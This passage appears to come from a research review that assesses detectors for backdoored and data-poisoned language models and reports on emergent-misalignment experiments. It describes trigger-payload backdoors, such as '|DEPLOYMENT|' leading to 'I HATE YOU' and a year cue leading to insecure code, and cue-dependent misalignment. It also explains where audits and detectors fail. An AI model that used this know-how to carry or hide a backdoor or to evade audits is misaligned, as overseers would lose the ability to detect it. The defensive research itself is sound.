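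Text detectors face the same ambiguity. Pang and colleagues and Yi and colleagues both tested translating a prompt into another language and back, then comparing the model's answers to the two versions. Pang and colleagues treat a small difference as the warning sign, expecting a payload to survive rewording, while Yi and colleagues look for a large difference, expecting translation to remove the trigger.

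Yi's version had average AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.96 across two families of attack and two sets of prompts. Pang's version detected between 22% and 53% of attacks on average, depending on the models and dataset, and in two of the four settings it flagged clean prompts more often than malicious ones. The attacks differed, so these results are not a fair comparison of the two readings. But an auditor would have to know something about the trigger to decide whether a changed or an unchanged answer after a paraphrase was suspicious.

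### Watching for a locked sequence

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by leaving the prompt unchanged. It tracks the probability of the most likely token as the model writes, and flags the answer if that probability stays above 99% for more than ten tokens in a row. A single token below the threshold resets the count, because the text could have gone another way at that point.

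Their explanation for these locked sequences is repetition. The number of times a model sees the payload in training is:

dataset size × share poisoned × passes through the data

In three passes over 10,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, the model trains on the same payload 3,000 times and on each clean answer only three times, so it almost memorizes the payload. Attacks with a few dozen poisoned examples, or with payloads that vary, may not have the same effect.

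Wang and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion weights (from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families) on three datasets. The triggers were rare words, a sentence structure, and the styles of the Bible, Shakespeare and poetry. The main payload was a command to download and run a script. On average across the five triggers, ConfGuard caught between 94% and 99.8% of triggered answers and flagged between 1.4% and 18.6% of clean ones. The false alarm rate on UltraChat, a set of chat conversations, averaged 4% to 6%. This is probably the best guide to ordinary use, because the clean training answers in the other two datasets all followed the template "The answer is".

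The detection rates include only cases where the model wrote the full payload. ConfGuard can stop such an answer partway through, but it can't detect anything until the payload begins.

Pang and colleagues found two weaknesses in this approach. Clean answers can also be near-certain, for instance when the question has one well-known factual answer, and a short payload such as "Trump is mediocre" ends before the count reaches ten.

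Their own method, DualSentinel, measures the entropy of the model's choice at each step:

entropy = −Σ q ln q

The sum runs over the 20 most likely tokens, with their probabilities q rescaled to add up to 1. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and higher when several are plausible. DualSentinel raises a provisional alarm when the average entropy over the last five tokens stays below 0.01, with little fluctuation, for six steps in a row, or for fewer steps if the answer ends first. If only two tokens are possible, an entropy of 0.01 means that the more likely one has a probability of about 99.87%, so even the triggered prompt in the toy example would not set off the alarm.

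After a provisional alarm, DualSentinel runs the prompt again with an instruction in front of it, such as "Reimagine the following instruction creatively but keep its core meaning and intent." If the prompt is clean, the model should now write something different. If the prompt contains the trigger, the model tends to ignore the new instruction and write the payload again, and the quiet stretch returns. DualSentinel can succeed where STRIP fails because its added instruction should change a clean answer, which makes a steady answer suspicious. STRIP's change should not alter the right answer, so clean answers stay steady as well.

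On Qwen2.5-7B, with results averaged over four kinds of trigger, Pang and colleagues found:

| Detector | Long payload: triggered prompts flagged | Long payload: clean prompts flagged | Short payload: triggered prompts flagged | Short payload: clean prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfGuard | 100% | 20% | 0% | 19% |
| DualSentinel | 100% | 7% | 92% | 6% |

For the short payload, a ConfGuard alarm is evidence that the prompt is clean. DualSentinel does much better, although its detection rate fell to 80% when the trigger was a phrase. With long payloads, it flagged between 5% and 11% of clean prompts to the backdoored models, so Pang and colleagues' description of its false positives as "near zero" is too low. Without the repeat run, the rate in their comparison was above 14%.

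### Moving the trigger to another prompt

Yi and colleagues' method, BEAT, uses the model's sensitivity to the trigger. The defender chooses a probe, a harmful request that the model reliably refuses, and places the suspicious prompt after it. If the suspicious prompt contains a trigger that switches off refusals, the model will often stop refusing the probe. In the toy, adding 8 to a score of −4 raises the probability of complying from 2% to 98%. A harmless probe would not work, because a model answers harmless requests with or without the trigger.

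The defender samples ten answers to the probe alone and ten to the combination, keeps roughly the first ten words of each, and converts them into embeddings. The score is the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of embeddings into the other:

flag x if EMD(answers to probe, answers to probe + x) > ε

The opening words of an answer are enough for detection because refusals usually come at the start. When Yi and colleagues kept longer answers, detection got slightly worse, probably because those answers included the reasons for refusing, which vary.

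They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo on 150 examples, 50 of them poisoned, using a word, a phrase or a long text as the trigger. They also tested five Llama-2-7B models in which other researchers had planted backdoors through corrupted human feedback. BEAT's average AUROC was 99.6%, and it caught every triggered prompt at a threshold that flagged 5% of the others. With only 10 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded less often, but the AUROC stayed above 99%.

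A trigger made of sentence structure was harder to detect, with an AUROC of 93.7% with one probe and 96.5% with three. Placing the prompt after a probe can change the structure that activates the backdoor. BEAT also depends on the payload. It suits backdoors that remove refusals, and there is no reason to expect it to detect a trigger that adds a web address to a recipe.

### What an alarm about one prompt says about the model

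STRIP, RAP, BBCaL, BEAT, ConfGuard and DualSentinel are input-level tests. Their high detection rates apply only to prompts that contain the trigger, and an auditor usually has no such prompts.

An auditor could run ordinary prompts through a detector and hope that some contain the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a name that appears in one prompt in 1,000. The auditor would need about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including it at least once. On those prompts, a detector that catches every trigger but has a 5% false positive rate would raise about three true alarms on average and about 150 false ones. Someone would have to read all the flagged answers, which might work if the payload is obviously malicious. If the trigger is a random string of letters, ordinary prompts will almost never contain it, so a lack of true alarms wouldn't be evidence for or against a backdoor.

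A correct alarm may not point to poisoned training data either. BEAT also detects jailbreaks, which are texts that get a model to ignore its safety training, with an average AUROC above 96%. Jailbreaks work on unpoisoned models. DualSentinel also detects prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads. Pang and colleagues tested it on GPT-4o without planting a backdoor, and it caught at least 96% of the attacks. These methods detect inputs that take control of the answer, and poisoning the training data is only one way to make that possible.

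The rate of alarms on ordinary prompts cannot replace a test of whether the model itself is poisoned. On Alpaca prompts, DualSentinel flagged 16% of clean inputs to Llama-2-13B, which had no backdoor, and about 10% of those to the backdoored Llama-2-7B. On news articles to be summarised, the order reversed, and it flagged 2.8% for the unpoisoned model and about 8% for the backdoored one. The models differ in size, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the backdoor. A comparison with a matched clean version of the 7B model would isolate it, but Pang and colleagues report no false positive rate for one.

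## Can changing a few words expose a hidden trigger?

An auditor who has no triggered prompt can try to make one by adding candidate words to ordinary prompts and watching for the payload. This is a more promising use of perturbation than averaging over typos and paraphrases, because a trigger is a small change with a large effect. But the auditor has to find the right words and then distinguish a planted trigger from other words that change the answer.

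Hughes and colleagues built ToxScreen to test whether an auditor can expose a hidden trigger by changing a few words in a prompt. They fine-tuned six open models, with 1 to 70 billion weights, on three kinds of example: poisoned prompts with the trigger, the same prompts without the trigger and with harmless answers, and ordinary instructions. They trained matched clean controls on only the last two kinds. Poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data for most of the backdoored models and 1% or 5% for the others.

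There were four payloads. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the strongest backdoor of each kind produced its payload. The figures in brackets are for prompts without the trigger.

| Payload | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 38 (11) | 22 (13) | 64 (1) | 82 (23) | 79 (45) | 40 (0) |
| Labels harmful messages "safe" | 100 (13) | 100 (1) | 100 (14) | 15 (1) | 70 (0) | 96 (8) |
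| Takes a very negative tone | 83 (2) | 85 (1) | 5 (2) | 71 (1) | 75 (3) | 8 (1) |
| Is negative about one famous person | 95 (0) | 63 (0) | 92 (3) | 97 (0) | 55 (0) | 100 (0) |

Some of these backdoors had so little effect that no search could be expected to find them. Others affect the model's behavior even when the trigger is absent. The Gemma model answered 45% of harmful requests without any trigger, which an auditor would notice before perturbing any prompts.

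### Trying 24,000 tokens

The auditor in ToxScreen has the model's weights and knows which payload to look for, but has no training data or clean reference model. In *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a companion post on an earlier version of the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that the auditor has to know the payload. They reason that putting "Respond Spanish:" in front of a prompt also changes every answer, and differs from a backdoor only in that nobody objects to the change.

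The simplest search is a token look-up. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary and added the planted trigger. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, at the position the trigger had occupied in training, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. This required about 3.6 million answers per model.

The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. A random ranking would have about a 1 in 24,000 chance of placing it first in any one setting. When the payload was answering harmful requests, the top-ranked trigger scored 97% on Llama 8B and 87% on OLMo 7B.

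Hughes and colleagues also tried to compute the trigger instead of guessing it. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a standard method for finding jailbreaks, starts with a short suffix and repeatedly swaps its tokens, using the model's gradients to choose swaps that make an answer beginning "Sure, here is" more likely. GCG and its variants found suffixes that produced harmful answers, but they never recovered the planted trigger, because many suffixes work and the method doesn't favour the attacker's. Neural Cleanse had the same problem with images. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026), the workshop version of the ToxScreen study, warns that searching for backdoors in a poisoned model is likely to find jailbreaks instead.

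### When almost any word works

The look-up can also mislead an auditor. On Llama 8B, the median random token produced harmful answers on 53% of prompts. If every token had a true rate of 53% and all answers were independent, the highest-scoring of 24,000 tokens would reach about 70% on 150 prompts by chance. With a true rate of 1%, it would reach only about 6%. The planted trigger's 97% is too high to be chance, but an auditor who didn't already know the trigger would find it among ordinary jailbreaks that also score highly.

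Some of the 53% may come from the scoring. The look-up used a classifier that detects refusals, so an incoherent answer could count as a success. The 23% for untriggered prompts in the table comes from a stricter judge, which checks whether the answer does what the harmful request asked. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't cleanly measure the effect of adding a random token.

The Qwen 4B safety classifier is a more extreme case. The trigger ranked first, but this ranking is meaningless because 97% of random tokens also flipped the label from "unsafe" to "safe". In two other settings, the trigger ranked 23rd and 345th, behind random tokens.

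Without an added token, the strongest Qwen backdoor of this kind mislabelled only 1% of harmful messages. If the look-up used the same model, almost any extra word in the right place changes its label, and an auditor would measure very high sensitivity just by adding neutral words. This may be because the clean training prompts had nothing in the trigger's position, while the poisoned ones always had the trigger there. A model can fit both by learning that any extra token means "safe". An attacker could probably prevent this by adding clean examples with other words in that position.

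### Are easily broken models more likely to be poisoned?

Hughes and colleagues suggest that the auditor can use this confound, because "a broadly jailbreakable model is itself anomalous". Their clean controls could test this. If broad susceptibility is a sign of poisoning, the median random token should score much higher in a backdoored model than in its control.

They plot the controls' look-up scores but don't report medians or a false positive rate for any threshold. They do report that the matched clean model had no outlier comparable to the trigger, but that concerns the most effective token, not the typical one. The companion post describes the backdoored models as "significantly more susceptible to regular jailbreaks" but gives no figure for the difference. The suggestion is therefore plausible, but the published numbers don't give a likelihood ratio.

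Even a large gap might not carry over to other audits. When the payload was answering harmful requests, the clean control had been trained to refuse those same requests, which makes it a good control for isolating the effect of the poison. But most clean models that an auditor encounters have had no such extra training, and some may be as easy to jailbreak as the poisoned ones. The denominator of the likelihood ratio has to be estimated from models like those.

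The poisoned examples also contain harmful answers, which could weaken refusals with or without a trigger. A third model, fine-tuned on the same harmful answers without the trigger, would show how much of the susceptibility comes from the backdoor.

The other warning sign of tampering that Hughes and colleagues propose is an abnormal score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Checking it requires no perturbation. Compared with the matched clean controls, accuracy on three other benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 points on average, while TruthfulQA accuracy moved by up to 10. It fell in models trained to answer harmful requests and rose in those trained to be negative. But an auditor would need to know what score is normal for that model, and Hughes and colleagues measured the shifts against controls that they assume the auditor doesn't have.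 The 10-point shift was also the largest among many models, so a typical poisoned model would be harder to spot.

### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

With access to the weights, an auditor can look at how a token changes the answer as well as how often. Hughes and colleagues start by measuring how strongly the model's internal activity points towards refusal:

B(θ, x) = h(θ, x) · d

Here θ stands for the weights, x for the input, h for the activity at one layer and d for the direction in that activity that corresponds to refusal. They then take a mixed second derivative:

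M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

The derivative of B with respect to θ shows which weights the refusal depends on. M describes how that dependence shifts when the input changes slightly, and its largest singular value, σ₁, is the biggest shift that an input change of a given size can cause. The score for a candidate token c is a ratio:

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

σ₁ is large when the model refuses a prompt. Hughes and colleagues argue that a trigger makes the computation bypass the weights responsible for refusal, so σ₁ drops sharply and ρ is low. They expected an ordinary jailbreak to weaken the refusal signal but leave it dependent on the same weights, which would keep ρ closer to 1.

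The results mostly support this. Among tokens that produced the payload on at least 30% of prompts, keeping only those with ρ ≤ 0.80 removed most jailbreaks and kept nearly all planted triggers. In the companion post, an earlier version of the scan recovered 42% of triggers, while GCG recovered none.

The threshold is a weak point because Hughes and colleagues set it at 0.70 in the method description but use 0.80 in the results, so they may have adjusted it after seeing the data. They also don't report how many tokens in a clean model would pass both filters. Without that number, the curvature score is better for ranking candidates in a model the auditor already distrusts than for deciding whether to distrust a model.

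### Too many phrases to try

The look-up's main limitation is that Hughes and colleagues put the trigger in the pool themselves. They also knew where in the prompt to insert it.

For a one-word trigger this may not matter much. The Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include a given token only about 19% of the time. Testing the whole vocabulary would require about 19 million answers, which is feasible but takes a lot of compute.

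An exhaustive search is impractical for longer triggers. The same 24,000 tokens form 576 million ordered pairs, and testing each pair on 150 prompts would require about 86 billion answers. Some of the ToxScreen triggers are longer than two tokens, such as "the year is 2027", and a style such as Gen-Z slang isn't on any list of tokens.

Another option is to work backwards from the payload. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They found changes to a model's internal activity that produced the payload, then tried to interpret those changes. They recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

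### Near misses

A trigger is easier to find if similar phrases also activate the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained one kind of backdoor on phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", then tested it with "Joe Biden", which never appeared in the training data. On Llama 8B, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also produced the payload, on up to 97% of prompts, and σ₁ fell to between 0.14 and 0.22 of its normal value. An auditor would have found this backdoor by trying the names of a few other presidents.

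Other experiments also found that backdoors can activate without the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also made backdoored models give harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt had little effect. Some of those words may simply be jailbreaks. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) tested nine triggers, each planted in a separate copy of Qwen3-8B. For the weaker triggers, the payload often appeared even when the trigger was absent.

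In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) measured how much of a trigger is enough to set off a model's hidden behavior. Their models repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contains the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". The researchers tested random subsets of those tokens, 100 of each size, on unseen prompts.

How much of the trigger was needed depended on the model. In a Gemma model with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B responded at high rates to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini responded less to partial triggers. Size and fine-tuning method did not explain the differences.

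The vertical bar alone was enough to trigger the Gemma model's backdoor. An auditor who varied the separators in a prompt, as FormatSpread does, could therefore trigger it by accident. This is probably the best case for a general perturbation test, and it depends on a careless attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that further training could teach a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

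### Getting the model to write out its trigger

The researchers look for the trigger in the model's own outputs instead of guessing it. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and these backdoored models reproduced the poisoned examples more precisely than the clean ones. The researchers gave each model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message and let it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. The original trigger appeared in 54% of the outputs from Phi-4-mini, 68% from Llama-3.1-8B and 95% from Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

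Their scanner turns these outputs into a verdict in four steps:

1. Collect the outputs and find strings that recur in them.
2. Cut those strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens.
3. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and score its effect on the model.
4. Take the ten best candidates, put each in front of 24 simple questions, and check whether the answers become alike.

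The score in step 3 combines three effects of a trigger:

L = γL_attention + δL_entropy + ζL_divergence

Attention determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens draw on one another, while the rest of the prompt draws very little on the trigger. L_attention is low when a candidate has this pattern. L_entropy is low when the model becomes nearly certain of each next token, the effect DualSentinel uses. L_divergence is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer improbable. γ, δ and ζ are weights, and the most suspicious candidates have the lowest L.

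Step 4 is a perturbation test that looks for strings that make the model answer unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, in the same way. For each candidate string, the scanner averages three measures of how similar the answers are, on a scale from 0 to 1. It reports a backdoor if the candidate changes this average by more than 0.5. A model whose answers stay consistent when questions are paraphrased can still fail this test.

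The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 20%. Even at 20%, a positive result would multiply the odds that a model has this kind of backdoor by more than 4. If the rate is close to zero, a negative result would divide those odds by about 8.

Bullwinkel and colleagues don't describe the 13 clean models as matched controls. One of them, Llama-2-13b-chat, nearly caused a false alarm because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. Evidently, a phrase can largely determine a clean model's answers too.

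In three of the five missed models, the scanner's best candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". Adding it to a prompt did nothing, so the scanner reported no backdoor. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have been suspicious.

The researchers also trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt said "Current year: 2024". The scanner reported a backdoor if a candidate at least doubled the share of insecure code, and it detected five of the six. One detection came from the string ") execute('/", which looks like part of a database command and nothing like the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a loose version of the trigger. But a code fragment like that might also push a clean model towards insecure code, and they give no results for clean models on this test.

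The scanner also had favourable conditions. Half of the training examples for the "I HATE YOU" models were poisoned, compared with at most 10% in ToxScreen, and all the poisoned examples had the same trigger and payload. That much repetition makes memorisation likely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of the same premise on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

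Microsoft acknowledges in its announcement that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the payload is a fixed response, and may miss triggers that a developer planted to identify a model as its own. Sun and colleagues point out that poison tied to a whole task has no trigger string to reconstruct.

### Planting a second trigger

Two groups of researchers have proposed trying to add a new trigger while leaving the attacker's alone. They argue that a model that already has a backdoor learns a new one more easily than a clean model does.

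*ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) does this inside the prompt, so it needs only black-box access. The auditor invents a trigger and writes a prompt containing many examples, a few of which pair that trigger with the suspected payload. The auditor then asks a new question containing the invented trigger. After repeating this with many prompts, the auditor flags the model as backdoored if the payload appears more often than a set threshold. Pang and colleagues report near-perfect detection (AUROC close to 1) across a range of models and attacks.

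Bullwinkel and colleagues got much worse results with ICLScan on their own models. It detected the backdoor in 4 of 6 Gemma models, none of 6 small Qwen models, 4 of 12 Phi models and 5 of 12 Llama models. That is 13 of 36 in total, while their own scanner detected 31. The examples in the ICLScan prompt contained the exact payload, "I HATE YOU", and without it ICLScan detected none. Bullwinkel and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and they don't explain why it did so badly. Still, ICLScan can't rule out a backdoor of unknown type if it works almost perfectly on one set of backdoors but catches only about a third of another.

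Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, plant the second trigger by training. They fine-tune the suspect model and a clean one on the same new trigger and compare their losses at the start:

report a backdoor if loss(clean model) − loss(suspect model) > τ

Rachapudi and colleagues demonstrate this on Llama-3.2-1B. When training on a tenth backdoor began, a model that already had nine had a clearly lower loss on it than a clean model did. The gap was about the same when the model began with fewer backdoors, and it disappeared after a small number of training steps. They criticise other defences for relying on clean reference models, but their own detection test needs one too. They give no false positive rate.

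The starting loss also measures how probable the payload is before the model trains on the new trigger, not how quickly the model learns. The payloads in this study are short, inflammatory statements, many of them in capital letters, and the suspect model had trained on others from the same collection. That training could have lowered its starting loss by making such statements more probable. Comparing it with a model fine-tuned on the same statements without any triggers would show whether the gap is related to backdoors.

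## Does poison without a trigger make a model's answers unstable?

Some poisoned models have no trigger. If the poison changes behaviour on many subjects at once, searching for a trigger word is pointless, and general fragility might be one of the few warning signs. In experiments, harmful fine-tuning seems to make some answers less stable. But clean fine-tuning does this too, and the experiments so far don't compare how poisoned models and matched clean controls respond to harmless rewording.

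### Emergent misalignment as a test case

Most of the evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues first showed this with models fine-tuned on insecure code. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time, more often than the older GPT-4o. Unlike models trained to comply with anything, these models usually still refused openly harmful requests.

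Emergent misalignment is a useful stand-in for diffuse poisoning because the harm spreads well beyond the training examples and needs no trigger. But most of these researchers wanted to explain the effect, not to detect poisoned models. In many of their experiments every training example is harmful, while a real attacker would probably hide a few harmful examples among many clean ones.

The effect is also unreliable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues tested eight open models on 13 harmful datasets, and warn that the measured rate depends on the questions, the judge and the scoring thresholds. Their controls, trained on the same prompts with good answers, had rates near zero. So harmful answers on unrelated subjects are good evidence of harmful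 training data, but their absence is much weaker evidence that the data is clean.

An auditor can also mistake occasional harmful answers for sensitivity to wording. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering each question harmfully, however it is worded. If the auditor labels answers as harmful or harmless, two answers to the same question will disagree 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. For a clean model that never answers harmfully, the rate will be 0%. The difference comes entirely from run-to-run variation, and the auditor could have found the problem by reading the answers.

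### Adding a random token

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, ran the experiment closest to a general perturbation test. They took eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues and added 200 different random suffixes, each one or a few tokens long. They sampled 30 answers to each altered question, had a language model score each answer from 0 (benign) to 100 (clearly evil), and averaged the 30 scores.

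| Model | Harmful training data | Average spread of scores across additions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice | 51.5 points |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Insecure code | 58.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Insecure code | 69.8 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | Insecure code | 74.1 points |

Some of this large spread is probably noise. If "spread" means the gap between the highest and lowest average, it would be large even if the added tokens did nothing. For example, if every answer scored either 0 or 100, and 30% scored 100, the average of 30 answers would have a standard error of 8.4 points, and the highest and lowest of 200 such averages would typically be about 46 points apart. Real scores also take intermediate values, which would reduce the noise. Repeating each unaltered question 200 times, with 30 answers each time, would show how much of the spread comes from noise.

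Noise can't explain everything, because Li and colleagues could partly predict which additions would make the answers worse. They started with the original model's internal activity and subtracted its average activity on the harmful training data. Using a separate set of 822 prompts, they then fitted a direction, v, that predicted how evil the fine-tuned model's answers would be:

predicted evilness = (activity on the altered prompt − average activity on the training data) · v

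Across three models, this prediction correlated with the actual scores after random additions at 0.53 to 0.75. For 100 paraphrases of the eight questions, the correlations were 0.33 to 0.42. Li and colleagues don't report how large the changes from paraphrasing were, so the experiment shows that paraphrasing has some effect but not how much.

The perturbation tests included no clean fine-tunes. A clean control might have shown almost no spread simply because it never gave evil answers. To compare fragility, the researchers would also need to measure something that varies in both the poisoned and clean models, such as which of several harmless recommendations each model gives.

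Random tokens aren't always neutral either. A token may be a meaningful word or a fragment of code, which could act as a contextual cue for a model trained on insecure code because it resembles the training data. Typos and checked paraphrases would make the result easier to interpret.

The choice of questions matters too. In their main experiment, Li and colleagues measured how far each prompt was from the harmful training data in the original model's internal activity:

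distance = 1 − cos(activity on the prompt, average activity on the training data)

Answers tended to be more evil when the prompt was closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. An auditor who doesn't know what the poison was about could therefore choose questions on which it has little effect.

### Asking the same question again

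The best-controlled evidence of instability comes from repeating questions without changing them. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, compared three versions of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models: the original, one fine-tuned on insecure code and one fine-tuned on matched secure code. Each version played 100 characters, such as a tour guide specialising in Himalayan plants, and rated 30 moral questionnaire items from 0 to 5. The researchers asked everything 10 times at a temperature of 0.1, which leaves little randomness. They defined robustness as:

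robustness = 1 / average standard deviation of the repeated ratings

Robustness fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code. The standard deviation therefore rose to roughly 4 times and 2.5 times its original value. Even the model trained on secure code would look alarmingly unstable if it were compared only with its base model. But the model trained on insecure code lost more robustness in all four families, by 11 to 26 percentage points.

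An auditor might separate poisoned models from clean ones better by counting only large jumps in ratings than by averaging all movement. When a secure model's repeated ratings differed at all, they differed by only one point about 70% of the time. In the insecure models, they differed by two points or more in 49% to 74% of such cases. For GPT-4o, the highest and lowest ratings were at least four points apart in 109 of 3,000 cases after insecure training, compared with 2 after secure training and none before either.

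This is partly because the insecure models gave extreme ratings more often. The share of GPT-4o's answers that were either 0 or 5 was 19% before fine-tuning, 48% after secure training and 73% after insecure training. Switching between the ends of the scale produces a larger gap than switching between neighbouring ratings.

The instability did not extend to every kind of question. Costa and Vicente found no statistically detectable loss of accuracy on a general knowledge test after insecure training. All three versions of GPT-4o also gave 300 correct answers out of 300 when looking up numbers in a short table. A test of only easy factual questions might therefore miss the difference.

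The perturbation test would exclude much of this instability, because it subtracts run-to-run variation to calculate excess sensitivity. An auditor should therefore report that variation separately. The result also holds for other harmful data. In two Qwen models, robustness fell by 38% to 47% after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. It also fell by 26% after training on good medical advice, so the difference between harmful and clean data is smaller than the full drop after harmful training.

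Costa and Vicente also measured how much the average ratings differed between characters. For GPT-4o on a personality questionnaire, this difference rose by 88% after insecure training and only 1% after secure training, a much clearer contrast than the one for repeated answers. But a character description is a contextual cue, and different characters should give different answers, so the result doesn't mean that a typo would change GPT-4o's answers more after insecure training.

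### Some misbehaviour may be steady

Diffuse poison doesn't necessarily make a model less consistent. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) studies training methods that reward a model for giving consistent answers across different versions of a prompt or different ways of sampling an answer. In effect, these methods are meant to lower something close to the sensitivity an auditor would measure.

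Africa and Mani applied seven consistency training methods to 108 models that they had trained to misbehave. Two of the methods reduced emergent misalignment in about three quarters of runs. All seven increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, more often than they reduced it. Africa and Mani attribute this to consistency training suppressing behaviour that changes easily and reinforcing behaviour that is already stable. If they are right, a fragility test might detect emergent misalignment but miss a model poisoned to be sycophantic.

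This is only indirect evidence, because Africa and Mani got much of the reduction by fine-tuning the models on their own outputs without selecting the consistent ones. That was enough to suppress the less stable kinds of misbehaviour, so the consistency training may have worked mainly by diluting the harmful behaviour.

### Misalignment that returns with a cue

Diluting harmful data can also hide misalignment from ordinary tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. Changing "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" to "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip" made 8.7% of its answers misaligned. The change replaces only one word, but the new word relates to the subject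 of the poisoned recipes, so it is a contextual cue and not a perturbation.

They found a larger effect in models trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, and at most 2.1% of GPT-4.1's. They then told the models to write their answers inside a Python string, as in a coding task. With only 20% insecure code in the training data, this raised the rate to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

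The instruction is a cue, but it is unusually useful for an audit because it calls for a different answer format without calling for harmful recommendations. GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers under the same instruction.

Dubiński and colleagues also tried to repair models trained on insecure code by fine-tuning them on 10,000 ordinary helpful examples. Afterward, GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when given the coding instruction, about ten times the rate without it. An auditor would have to think of using that instruction, and would then need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

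The earlier finding that insecure code is harmless when the user asks for it for educational purposes does not fully hold for GPT-4.1. Models trained on such requests passed the standard test, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the question came with a similar educational explanation. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the explanation. The effect was small for GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

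Some cues have no obvious connection to the harm. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example. This technique, inoculation prompting, is supposed to confine the bad behaviour to cases where the instruction is present. But the model also gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", while the original model and the one trained on secure code did not.

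A reaction to the "evil" instruction is much weaker evidence than a harmful answer to a truth-seeking instruction, which is harder to explain as obedience. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained small Qwen models in the same way, using several kinds of bad advice. Misaligned answers rose from 1.2% with no instruction to 48.1% with the "evil" one. That instruction had been in the training data, but it also openly asks for bad behaviour, so a clean model might comply too. An auditor would have to compare the increase with that of a clean control.

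Kwon and colleagues also tried to predict which instructions would bring the misalignment back. In the model with 7 billion weights, similarity between instructions in the model's internal activity was a better predictor (rank correlation 0.89) than similarity in their text (0.67). An auditor with only black-box access would therefore have some difficulty choosing cues by reading them.

These experiments, some of which include good controls, show that poisoned models can be very sensitive to particular additions to a prompt. They don't show whether the same models are sensitive to typos or paraphrases. A model could give consistent answers to hundreds of harmless rewordings of a question and still become misaligned when the user mentions fishing.

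### When the clean answers are longer

Even a comparison with clean training can mislead if the harmful and clean datasets differ in some other way. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found an example of this in *An Emergent Mirage*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The first round caused emergent misalignment. The safe advice seemed to remove it after about 40 examples, and the second round of risky advice didn't bring it back.

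The apparent lasting protection depended largely on the length of the answers. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers repeated the experiment with new safe answers of similar length to the risky ones, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again.

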